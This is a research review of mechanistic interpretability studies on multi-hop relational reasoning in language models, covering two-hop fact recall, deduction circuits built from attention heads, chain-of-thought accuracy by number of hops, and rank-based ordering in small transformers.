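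The LoRA models stayed accurate on stories of 11 to 15 hops, whereas the fully fine-tuned ones got worse. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth on ten hops has no layers left for fifteen. This would fit a depth limit, but full fine-tuning also destroyed the models' general language ability, so the drop in accuracy may have come from other damage. The longest stories also may not require much more composition. CLUTRR's family trees have only three generations, so long stories contain more siblings, and adding a sibling usually leaves the answer unchanged.

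After either kind of training, information about earlier relations flowed into later relation words before the model reached the question. This looks like composing while reading, which Qin and colleagues mostly didn't find in models without such training. A likely reason is that these stories end with a question about the two ends of the chain, so keeping a running answer helps. But patching can't show whether the later words hold a running answer or just copies of the earlier relations.

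### Two-hop questions about known facts

Most research on combining relations in one pass uses facts the model learned in training rather than facts in the prompt. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked six Llama and Pythia models questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions it could answer without the song title or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), since a model can get those right without finding the bridge entity.

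The search for the entities used a method called Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a placeholder at the end of a second prompt. The text before the placeholder lists a few names with short descriptions. If the model continues by describing John Lennon, the copied state contained information about him in a form the model can use.

When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of "Imagine" at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 13.5. When the model knew both facts but answered incorrectly, these averages rose to 11.9 and 17.2. Biran and colleagues concluded that the first hop happens in early layers and the second in later ones, and that the model often fails because it finishes the first hop too late to use the layers that could make the second.

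The timing alone supports this only moderately. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in fewer than half of the Llama 3 8B questions, whether the model answered correctly or not. In two of the six models, Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

Back-patching is a more direct test. The researchers record a hidden state at a late layer, run the same question again, and insert the state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it goes through the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This shows that the missing ability is often present in the model's earlier layers. It doesn't show how often patching between one fixed pair would work, because a question counts if any pair succeeds, and a 32-layer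 model has 496 pairs.

*MicroLens* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the same order, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma 3 4B. At the last token, "Texas" became readable three layers before "Austin". Replacing Texas with California in the hidden states at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento", which shows that it used the state to find the capital. The state became readable before the capital in 92% of the 25 American questions the model could answer. These timings depend heavily on the read-out method. At "Dallas", the read-out MicroLens favours found Texas from layer 7, while the logit lens found it only from layer 22.

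### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenged the idea that models go through the hops in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops, and found that the final answer sometimes became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Among questions where both became readable in Llama 3, this happened in 37% of those with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four.

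On average, two-hop questions still followed the older account. In Llama 3, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. But with four hops, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues explain this with what they call horizontal recall. As the model processes the question, each word makes some facts easier to recall, so the model can recall a likely answer before it has worked through the hops. For example, the words "capital" and "country" alone make a few famous capitals more likely. Later attention layers select from the recalled facts.

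The evidence for the reversal is tentative. It appears in Llama 3's averages on four-hop questions, but GPT-J's answers came after the first bridge entity, on average, at every chain length. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, where it can produce common countries or cities by chance. When the researchers kept only the outputs most similar to the question, Llama 3's gap on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

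It is also unclear whether the early answers affect the output. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced individual activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the name in the question. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations near the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the name. In Llama 3, it lowered the probability much less than replacing those at the name. So in Llama 3, the model whose averages show the reversal, the early states that contain the answer seem to contribute relatively little to the output. The results are good evidence that a later entity can become readable before the earlier hops finish, but much weaker evidence that capable models skip the hops.

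### When the second fact is in the wrong layers

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of familiar associations by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities. The model was trained on every fact individually, but also on two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts.

The model eventually answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95%. When the second fact came from the other 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could state that fact.

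The researchers first checked whether the bridge entity was the problem. By layer 5, the model's state at the first relation contained this entity. They replaced that state with one for the same entity reached through a different fact. For John Lennon as "the performer of Imagine", this would mean using the state from a question that identifies him as the performer of another song. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Later it usually didn't, and this change coincided with the model's improvement on new questions. The model had learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it, which lets the second hop work with any first hop.

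This consistency didn't help with facts that had never served as a second hop. Zhang and colleagues argue that the upper layers had never stored these facts. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity is ready only at layer 5, so the upper layers must retrieve the second fact. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, without any new two-hop questions, substantially improved accuracy, which supports this explanation.

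In a looped version of the model, the same four layers run twice. Accuracy on questions whose second fact came from the 5% rose to 97% if the first fact came from the 95%, and to 84% if both facts came from the 5%. On natural-language questions, the figures were 79% and 66%. Looping helped because the layers that store a fact run again after the bridge entity is available. The gain didn't come from extra depth, since the looped model still applies eight layers in total. Looping also made the bridge entity's state much more similar to the state the model computes when it reads that entity's name, so the lower layers could process it in the usual way.

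*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports a related pattern. As the number of loops increased from one to six, the model could answer longer chains, and intermediate entities further along a chain became readable at a similar pace.

### Two explanations of the written bridge entity

A model might write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and then name the right spouse. One explanation is that writing the bridge entity, John Lennon, gives it another pass through the early layers, which store whom he married. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that the written name enriches the context and makes the next fact easier to recall. They think back-patching works similarly, by strengthening recall in early layers.

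Experiments on newly learned facts in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) support the first explanation, with a qualification. The questions described the bridge entity without naming it, for example by asking for the head of state of "the country of citizenship of" some person. At the end of the description, Shi replaced the hidden state with the one the model computes for the country's name in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". This worked at layers 2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and at layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3 8B. Accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, which is 60–90% of the accuracy the models reached when the question named the country. Inserting the same kind of state at late layers failed.

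The form of the hidden state matters as well as its timing. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact, such as a person's new citizenship, Qwen2.5 7B could state the fact but rarely use it as a first hop. At layer 24, near the point where the second hop stops using the bridge entity, the hidden state was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions. Replacing that one state at a suitable layer with the state the model itself produces for the new country roughly doubled accuracy, to about 54%. Using the state for an unrelated country or the old one gave at most 20% accuracy. For facts the model already knew, the same kind of replacement raised accuracy from 51% to 68%.

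So to make the second hop, the model needs the bridge entity early enough and in a form its layers can use, but not necessarily more layers or more text. A written name meets both conditions, because the model has been trained extensively on names. This refines the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second, since having the bridge entity in a usable form in an early layer could also make the answer easier to recall. Shi's experiments involved no written steps, and Liu and colleagues offer their account of chain of thought as an interpretation of earlier results.

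The explanations imply different results if the model writes something else. Yoko Ono belonged to the art movement Fluxus, so the word "Fluxus" might make her easier to recall, but it can't serve as an input to the relation "spouse of". If the benefit comes from easier recall, inserting a sentence about Fluxus should raise accuracy on the question about Imagine. The sentence should have little effect if the benefit comes from looking up John Lennon in the early layers.

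They also differ on which questions should benefit. If writing helps by returning the bridge entity to the early layers, it should help most when the model identifies that entity late, and least when it identifies it early but still answers wrongly. Researchers could sort failures by when the model identifies the bridge entity, then let it write the entity down. Researchers would need more than one read-out to measure this timing, because read-outs disagreed by fifteen layers over Texas. A similar gain for both groups would suggest that writing the name helps in some way other than correcting the timing.

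Zhang and colleagues' experiment favours the first explanation because it used random facts, which have few associations that could lead a model to an answer. For questions about famous people, both effects may well contribute.

### Accuracy by number of hops with written steps

Writing out steps lets a model combine relations one pair at a time, but accuracy still falls as chains grow. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) tested five models on CLUTRR, using 3,073 stories of 2 to 10 hops and a prompt that asked for written steps. Each model had one attempt and chose from 21 family relations.

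| Model | 2–3 hops | 4–5 hops | 6–7 hops | 8–10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% | 74% | 65% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 66% | 54% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 57% | 44% | 26% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% | 30% | 29% | 19% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the top two rows probably understate what current models can do. Comparing the figures directly with those of Curth and colleagues also wouldn't measure the benefit of writing out steps, because the models, stories and answer choices all differ.

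GPT-5.4's accuracy seems to fall on longer stories because there are more steps to get wrong, not because each step is harder. A story with k hops takes k − 1 compositions. If each one succeeds independently with probability p, the model gets a fraction p^(k−1) of k-hop stories right. Assuming an even spread of lengths within each range, GPT-5.4's result on 2–3 hops implies that p is about 0.927. This predicts 77%, 66% and 55% for the longer ranges, close to the measured 78%, 68% and 60%.

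Many of these mistakes involve direction, because the model often has to reverse a stated relation before composing it, as in the grandmother puzzle. Failing to reverse the relation accounted for 75% of the errors that Chen and Ma's checker detected in GPT-5.4's steps and 78% in Claude's. The smaller models more often composed two relations incorrectly. Hardly any model invented a relation.

Reading the stories may also account for some of the difficulty. When GPT-5.4 extracted the stated relations and a program composed them, accuracy on 8–10 hops was still only 70%. But the program can fail on a whole chain if one relation is missing or misdirected.

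Chen and Ma then corrected faulty steps using a table of family relations and let the model continue from the corrected text. On problems with 8–10 hops, this raised accuracy from 60% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 14% to 63% for Gemma. These gains suggest that the models use their written steps, because corrections should help little if the answer were fixed beforehand. However, when the correction falls on the last composition, the corrected text already contains the answer and the model only has to copy it, so we can't tell from the gains how much correcting an intermediate step changes the reasoning that follows.

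### Several paths to one answer

Relational problems are harder when the chain is long, and also when combining two relations leaves several possibilities. In *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) tested models on relations between regions in space and between intervals in time, where this often happens. For example, if region A touches B from outside and B partly overlaps C, then A could be separate from C, touch it from outside, partly overlap it, or lie inside it with or without touching its edge. To find the one correct relation, a model may have to follow several paths through the problem and keep only the possibilities that all of them allow.

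The prompt included a full table of compositions, so the models only had to apply it. On nine-hop problems with a single path, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 90% on spatial problems and 78% on temporal ones. With two paths, its scores fell to 48% and 44%, and with three, to 30% on both. Guessing would give about 13% and 8%. Each score comes from only 50 problems, so a score of 48% could be off by about 14 percentage points, but the drop from one path to two is far too large to be due to chance.

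An older model scored 90% on nine-hop spatial problems, while GPT-5.4 scored 60% on family stories of similar length. This suggests that composing a long chain isn't the main obstacle. The spatial problems gave the relations as labelled links between numbered points, and the model could look up every composition, so it didn't have to interpret prose or remember family rules.

Several paths are harder to handle than one in a chain of thought because the model has to write down sets of possibilities and return to them later. Khalid and colleagues examined the written steps of two smaller reasoning models, versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These models often failed to list all the paths, and the smaller one wrote less as the number of paths grew. Both scored near or below chance on most of the problems. For o3-mini, whose full chain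 of thought OpenAI doesn't reveal, accuracy fell roughly in line with how many times a problem required combining sets of possibilities. Khalid and colleagues warn that newer models may soon make their results obsolete.

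## Attention heads in step-by-step deduction

A written reasoning step is easier to study if researchers know in advance what each word should be. Deduction from simple rules makes this possible. For example, if lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then Max is a tumpus. A model that has seen a few worked examples will write such steps in much the same form every time, so researchers can treat predicting each word as a small task and look for the attention heads that perform it.

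### Ten tasks in five sentences

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to study attention heads in step-by-step deduction. It used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. One puzzle states that tumpuses are bright, that lempuses are tumpuses and that Max is a lempus, then asks whether Max is bright. The model can't have learned anything about lempuses in training, so it has to take the relations from the prompt. After six worked examples, it should first write "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a tumpus." It should then use that result to write "Tumpuses are bright. Max is bright."

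For each of the five sentences, the model has two tasks, choosing a subject and then completing the sentence. In three of the completions, it copies a statement from the question. In the other two, "Max is a tumpus" and "Max is bright", it combines two relations.

To find the heads that combine relations, the researchers replaced every head's output at one position with an average. They then restored one head at a time and measured how much closer the model's next-word probabilities came to the original ones. To find the heads that copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the word the model should copy. The sets of heads for different types of task overlapped heavily, and the heads chosen for combining relations did well on all ten tasks. With 361 to 549 of its 1,024 heads left, depending on the task, the model kept 88–100% of its correct answers.

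A third to a half of all heads is too many for a useful description of a mechanism, and their scores barely differ. Nearly half the heads scored between 0.305 and 0.315, where 1 means full restoration. Removing heads with average scores did the least damage, so Dutta and colleagues kept heads with unusually low scores as well as high ones. But a low score means that restoring the head helped less than usual, and it is unclear why such a head would matter more than an average one.

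The solution format may also explain why copying and combining use the same heads. In all the worked examples, the conclusion ends with the same category as the sentence before it, as when "Max is a tumpus" follows "Lempuses are tumpuses". Once a model has written the first two sentences, it can therefore write the conclusion by copying the last word of the second sentence, without combining the two.

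### A change halfway through the layers

Dutta and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of hidden states to test whether heads move information between related categories. The probe classified each pair by whether the prompt linked the two words ("lempuses are tumpuses"), denied a link ("wumpuses are not red") or left them unrelated. Accuracy rose from the first layer, peaked between layers 10 and 15, and then declined. The probe also worked on invented words that were not in its training data, and it was about as accurate when the prompt contained no worked examples.

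The researchers infer that heads in the first half of the model copy information from "lempus" to "tumpus", so that later heads can treat the two as connected. The probe results are only moderate evidence for this. A linear probe failed, and the probe that worked had four layers, so it may have done some of the comparison itself. Linked words also came from the same sentence, whereas unrelated words came from separate parts of the puzzle, so the probe could distinguish them even if each hidden state only contained information about neighbouring words.

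A second measurement suggested that the model's heads start to follow the prompt at around layer 16. The researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output at each token and took the most probable next token. If the prompt contained the current token and the predicted one in that order, they counted the head as following the prompt. In all ten tasks, heads in the first half of the model mostly produced continuations that were likely given the training data, while those in the second half followed the prompt much more often.

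The heads that wrote the correct word into the final hidden state also appeared only from about layer 16. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model has a "functional rift" around its middle layers, where it switches from using associations learned in training to using the contents of the prompt.

The later layers clearly do something different, but I-before-E neatness of this kind deserves some doubt.

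This rule has exceptions, because the probe found relations from the prompt in the earliest layers. Early heads may carry the same information in a form that the logit lens misses, as it missed Texas in the Dallas example. It is safer to say that the first half of the model mostly moves information between positions and the second half turns it into words.

### Parallel routes to the same word

Once the model has written a few sentences, the next word may appear both in the question and in the model's own solution. To find out which copy the model uses, Dutta and colleagues worked backwards from the heads that wrote the answer. They found the position each head attended to most, identified the earlier heads that had written the relevant token there, and repeated this down to the first layer.

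In one example, the model had written "Stella is impus. Impus is jompus. Stella is" and the next word should be "jompus". Three heads wrote the answer, which four earlier heads took from the question and another four took from the sentence the model had just written. In the first two sentences of a solution, the answer isn't in the written steps yet, so the heads take it from the question. Some heads, mainly in the first half, also took the right word from the worked examples, where it belonged to a different puzzle. This became less common as the solution went on.

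As the model writes more steps, its attention heads can read from those steps as well as from the question. Dutta and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that models use their chain of thought. The heads do attend to written steps, but the researchers didn't block the model from reading either source, so it might have produced "jompus" equally well from the question alone. Changing the word in only the question or only the written steps would show which copy the model uses.

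The model solved only 35.9% of these puzzles with every step correct, and the analysis of attention heads used cases it got right. The study covers one model and one solution template and leaves out the feed-forward parts of the layers.

### One step in a symbolic format

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied four newer models with a format that makes each decision explicit. Letters stand for facts, and the prompt numbers its rules, such as "Rule2: If O then U". The model keeps a list of known facts, called KB, and writes each step like this:

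KB = {O, M, J, F}
=> F(KB['O'], Rule2) => 'U'

The second line means that fact O and rule 2 together give U, which the model then adds to the list. The task is hard even in this form. Qwen3 8B got about 65% of steps right and Llama 3.1 8B about 50%.

The models gave most tokens in a correct solution a probability of at least 0.8. The less certain tokens were mainly those where a model chose a fact, decided whether to add another fact, or chose a rule. To trace each decision, the researchers made a second prompt in which a changed fact or rule led to a different choice. They then patched heads from the original prompt into the second, one at a time. They classed a head as a reading head if patching it at the changed statement restored the original choice, and as a decision head if patching it at the token just before the choice did so.

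The models begin the step above by reading the facts and rules. In all four models, the reading heads were in earlier layers than the decision heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, three reading heads (heads 1 and 2 in layer 10 and head 12 in layer 11) read facts, the conditions of rules, and whole rules.

After writing 'O', the model has to check whether O is enough. If rule 2 were "If O, M then U", it would need to add M before choosing the rule. The heads that match conditions in this way are in the middle layers. In Llama, head 12 in layer 19 received information about the conditions from heads in layers 11 and 12. (The paper also lists a connection from layer 12 down to layer 11, which a transformer can't make, so one of those labels must be wrong.)

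The model then selects the rule. In Llama, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points, and in the Qwen models the strongest head raised it by more than 12. Llama gathered information about the rule in layers 17 and 28. These results may partly reflect the text just before the rule number. In the paper's example, the two prompts differ in both the rule and the fact the model has already written there, so a head could restore the rule number by carrying information about that fact.

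Finally, the model writes U, the conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues did not patch this token because the models were usually confident about it once they had chosen the rule. Their results therefore explain more about how a model chooses what to use in a step than about how it applies the rule.

The researchers also describe an order of functions through the layers that recurs in all four models. The shallowest of these heads match conditions. Progressively deeper heads follow the search strategy in the worked examples, select facts and rules, and determine whether to stop adding facts. This order describes depth and can't be read as a sequence of events within one forward pass, because the researchers measured the functions at different tokens. For example, the model writes the fact before the rule number, so a head in layer 30 that acts before the fact runs earlier than a head in layer 19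 that acts before the rule number.

### Removing the heads, and what the format imposes

To test whether the models need these heads, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the top five heads (eight in Phi-4) for each of six roles. This removed about 3% of all heads. On the letter puzzles, the share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in every model, while removing a random 3% of heads reduced it much less.

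The heads also mattered in two established tests, PrOntoQA and ProofWriter. With them removed, Phi-4 scored 44.6% on the first, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on the second, which has three. Both scores are no better than guessing. The model still wrote solutions in the right format, but the steps no longer made sense. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing the heads for one type of decision did about as much harm as removing heads at random, but removing the heads for all types did considerably more, so at least some of them are used for more than deduction.

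The two logic tests used different puzzles but the same symbolic format as the original experiments, and that format may be responsible for much of the division of labour. It makes the model choose a fact before a rule and gives each choice its own token. In ordinary prose, a model that writes "Lempuses" has chosen both the fact and the rule with one word. Because the rules are numbered, the model can select one by finding the label of the matching line, which may need different heads from restating the rule. The model also writes out the known facts after every step, so it doesn't have to work out again which ones it has derived.

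The heads could well perform similar functions in free text, but testing this would require removing them while the model writes ordinary sentences. Nguyen and colleagues also patched one decision at a time, rather than following a relation through a whole chain of thought.

### Completing a rule, link by link

In a very small model, it is possible to follow every connection. Maltoni and Ferrara, in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no feed-forward parts. The prompt gives five implications in random order, followed by a question:

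C>D,A>B,B>C,E>F,D>E | A>F

The model must write the chain in order, "A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F", and then 1 if the conclusion follows or 0 if it doesn't. Only about a fifth of training runs on 3,072 examples succeeded within 250 passes through the data, but those models were almost perfect on new problems.

Suppose that the model has just written "A>" and needs to produce B:

1. At the "B" in the prompt's "A>B", the layer 1 head has copied A from two positions earlier. The hidden state there now contains both B and A.
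2. At the ">" the model has just written, the layer 1 head copies A from the position before it.
3. In layer 2, the query at this ">" contains A. It matches the key at the prompt's "B", which also contains A.
4. The value at that position contains B, so the head passes on B, and the model writes it.

The key records which letter leads to this position, and the value records which letter is there. This attention head is a form of induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

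The softmax formula shows how selective the match has to be. At the first written ">", the head can read from 26 positions, including its own. If the right position scores 8 and the others score 0, it gets a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 25) ≈ 2,981 / 3,006, or 99.2%. These scores are hypothetical, but Maltoni and Ferrara measured the same average weight on the right position over 4,096 new problems.

The researchers decoded the queries, keys and values by approximately reversing the matrices that produce them and then applying the output layer. The expected letter was almost always the top result, with an average rank of 1.006 for queries, 1.040 for keys and 1.000 for values. The method involves some tuning, since the researchers had to choose how much of each matrix to keep. They also observed the model without changing its internal states. However, a model with only two heads has few other ways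 to find the letter.

The model uses a similar search to link one rule to the next. At the comma after "A>B", it looks for a rule that begins with B. To decide between 1 and 0, it takes F from the question and checks whether F ends any of the implications it has written. The final answer in this model therefore depends on the written steps, but reading them is a separate skill from writing them. At one point in training, the model wrote every chain correctly but got only 54.7% of the final answers right, little better than guessing.

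### Horizontal and vertical reasoning

Maltoni and Ferrara call this horizontal reasoning, because each written token helps the model find the next one. In vertical reasoning, the model reasons across its layers before it writes the first token. A written solution can involve either kind.

They show this with a task from an earlier study by Brinkmann and others, in which a model receives the links of a tree in random order and writes the path from the root to a given leaf. In one tree, the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. Node 4 branches to both 8 and 13, so the model must find which branch leads to 9 before it can write 8. Since every node has only one parent, the easiest solution is to start at 9 and work backwards.

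A six-layer model learned to trace a path up a tree at the last token of the prompt. If the path ends at node 9, for example, one layer finds the parent of 9, the next finds the parent of that node, and so on. The results accumulate in the same hidden state, and the model then writes them out from the root down. It reached 99.9% accuracy, even though some paths had more links than the model had layers. For these longer paths, it seems to build several partial paths at other positions and join them near the end, but nobody has fully explained how.

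The two-layer model scored only 54% on this task. When Maltoni and Ferrara had it write the same path from leaf to root, so that each node followed from the one before it, it reached 99.7% after two passes through the training data. A model that states "Carol's grandmother is Alice" before giving reasons faces the harder version, because the first sentence already requires both hops.

Training on written chains also affected whether the models learned to reason. When the researchers trained a six-layer model to give only the final 1 or 0 on the implication task, it memorised the training examples and guessed on new ones, even with 150,000 examples. A model trained without written steps succeeded on an earlier version of the task, but only by counting the different letters in the prompt, since false examples contained one more. In the tree task, the written path can't guide the first choice,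 but it provides easier targets: the models first learned to predict the nodes near the leaf, then the more distant ones.

### Late reading of the stated facts

Pretrained models also reason vertically when they have to answer immediately. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The models had to reply "True" or "False" without writing any steps.

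The problems covered eleven rules of logic and needed one or two hops. When the researchers neutralised different parts of the prompt layer by layer, the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late ones. This order stayed the same when they put the expression before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

The facts in the prompt still affected the answer in late layers. In the patching experiments, the researchers changed a truth value in the prompt, then restored the original hidden state at that word in a late layer. This moved the answer back towards the original one, especially in two-hop problems. Since the answer comes from the last position, restoring the earlier word can affect it only if some head in that layer or above still reads from that word. Chen and colleagues call this fact retrospection, though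 the patches show only that the model still reads the facts in late layers, not that it stopped and then returned to them.

Models did more of this late reading on harder problems. Among rules with the same number of hops, late patches had a larger effect on those that a model got wrong more often. The correlation averaged 0.449 across the four models and two prompt orders, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This doesn't show that difficulty causes the late reading, because the rules also differ in how many facts and operators they involve.

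The results are strongest for the two Qwen3 models. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of problems that a model answered correctly both before and after the change. When the facts came first, Qwen3 8B answered about 75% of pairs correctly, compared with only 38% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35% for Mistral 7B. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so the samples for the weaker models may include many lucky guesses. The researchers also identified heads that attend from the question or the expression back to the truth values. Removing these heads clearly hurt the Qwen3 models' performance more than removing other heads at random. In Llama, removing any of the three identified types of head did similar damage, and even random removals damaged Mistral's performance.

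Writing out the intermediate result might reduce the model's need to read the original facts in late layers. In a two-hop problem, a model that has written "C is True" could read the value from that sentence in an early layer instead of working it out again from A and B. Patching the original facts before and after the model writes this sentence would test this. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to written steps.

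### Similar functions, but not clearly the same mechanism

Two other studies describe heads with comparable functions in models that answer without a written chain. *A Implies B* (Hong, Luo and Dikkala, 2025) studied problems with implications. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, it found heads in Mistral and Gemma 2 models that locate the relevant rule, move information, process it and select the answer. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas) found a circuit for syllogisms that involves suppressing the middle term, the category that links the two premises. In the Max example, the middle term would be "lempus", which the model needs to reach "tumpus" but mustn't give as the answer.

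All of these models have to find a relevant statement and use it to choose a word, so it is unsurprising that researchers find heads that seem to do both. These include the symbolic heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama 3 70B. It is harder to determine whether the heads do this in the same way.

The induction head is the best candidate for a shared mechanism. Maltoni and Ferrara traced one from query to value, and Dutta and colleagues interpret many of their results in terms of similar heads. The latter infer this from overlapping sets of heads and from the positions those heads attend to, without decoding a match between a query and a key. Nguyen and colleagues show that certain heads are needed to select a rule, but these could be either induction heads or heads that respond to a decision made in earlier layers. Suppressing the middle term has no obvious counterpart in the two-layer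 model, where the next letter is the one that follows the arrow.

The studies also report different numbers of heads, but they measured different things. Dutta and colleagues needed at least a third of the model's heads to preserve most correct answers, while Nguyen and colleagues found that removing 3% was enough to break the reasoning. Both results could hold for the same model, since a process that relies on hundreds of heads can fail when it loses thirty important ones.

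The evidence therefore supports similar functions more than a common mechanism. Nguyen's and Chen's groups both studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, so a direct comparison is possible. If removing the heads that select rules in written steps also stopped these models from answering Chen's problems without written steps, the two kinds of reasoning would share at least some essential parts. If it affected only the written steps, the heads might be specific to the symbolic format or to reasoning that depends on text the model has already produced.

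## Ordering items by position on a line or by written comparisons

A model can hardly solve the rule puzzles without following links from one category to the next, but orderings allow a shortcut. If Ada is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cy, then Ada is taller than Cy. Psychologists call this transitive inference. A reasoner can make it by combining the two comparisons or, more directly, by using a rough idea of each person's height. These methods lead to different mistakes, so researchers can look for evidence of each in a model's answers as well as in its hidden states.

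### Two ways to order five people

Suppose Ada is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Cy, Cy is taller than Dee, and Dee is taller than Ed. Is Bob taller than Ed?

A reasoner could give everyone a rank while reading, from 5 for Ada down to 1 for Ed. It could then answer the question with one comparison. Bob has 4 and Ed has 1, so Bob is taller. Or it could store only the statements and chain them when the question comes, much as models mostly seem to do with family links. Bob is taller than Cy, Cy is taller than Dee, and Dee is taller than Ed, so Bob is taller than Ed. The distance between two people is the number of links between them, which is three for Bob and Ed.

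Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, call ranking the geometric strategy and chaining the algebraic strategy. They derive opposite predictions from simple assumptions about errors. For ranking, they assume that the reasoner perceives the difference between two ranks with some random noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a correct answer at distance d is

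P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. People far apart in rank are hard to confuse, so accuracy rises with distance. For chaining, they assume that the reasoner can take at most K steps and guesses if the chain needs more. If the chain takes L steps, then

P(correct) = ½ + ½ · P(L ≤ K)

Longer chains run out of steps more often, so accuracy falls. The table uses their values of σ = 3 and K equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Its simplifying assumptions are that the chain runs straight from one person to the other and that neighbours need no chain.

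| Distance | Example | Ranking | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob and Cy | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | Bob and Dee | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | Bob and Ed | 84% | 80% |
| 4 | Ada and Ed | 91% | 70% |

Changing σ and K changes the exact percentages but not whether they rise or fall. Psychologists call the rise with distance the symbolic distance effect and have found it many times in people and other animals, including pigeons and monkeys.

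Questions about Ada and Ed are a poor test of either method. Ada is the taller person in the only statement that mentions her, so a reasoner can guess, without using ranks or chains, that she is taller than anyone else. Careful experimenters therefore leave out questions about the two ends of the order or report those results separately.

### How small transformers come to rank or to copy

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on orderings of seven images. In one version, the order was the same throughout training and never appeared in the prompt, so the network had to store it in its parameters. The training questions were only about neighbours, but the network did better than chance on every distant pair, and its accuracy rose with distance. The main axis of variation in its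 final hidden states arranged the pairs by how far apart the two items were and which one ranked higher.

In another version, every prompt had a new order. Each prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers, then ended with a question about one of them. This network learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer, using induction heads. Its accuracy was at chance on distant pairs that didn't include an end item. Training had not rewarded anything beyond copying. When the researchers added distant pairs to the training questions, the network learned to infer those too, but without a symbolic distance effect.

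Some networks were trained on linear rules and never on orderings. Each prompt gave pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a new rule, and the network had to predict the next output. These networks could still infer the order of distant pairs from the neighbouring pairs in a prompt. They showed the distance effect and had no clear induction heads. Geerts and colleagues suggest that learning linear rules makes a network more likely to give each item its own score. If Ada's score is above Bob's and Bob's is above Cy's, then Ada's must be above Cy's.

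Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, offers a reason why such scores might appear even if a network sees only neighbours. Let h(i) be the vector for item i and s(i) its position along the direction that the network uses to compare items. Training has to keep neighbours at least some margin γ apart, while weight decay, which penalises large parameters, favours short vectors:

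minimise Σ ‖h(i)‖² subject to s(i+1) − s(i) ≥ γ

Any part of an item's vector perpendicular to the line adds length without helping the comparison, so the best solution puts every item on the line. It also spaces the items equally and centres them on zero. With γ = 1, the five people would have scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, whose squares add up to 10. Scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would order them just as well, but their squares add up to 55.

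The vectors in one-layer transformers trained on 10, 15 or 20 items lay close to a line. With 15 items, positions along the main axis correlated with the true ranks at 0.96. The networks were also more confident about distant pairs, even when they answered every pair correctly.

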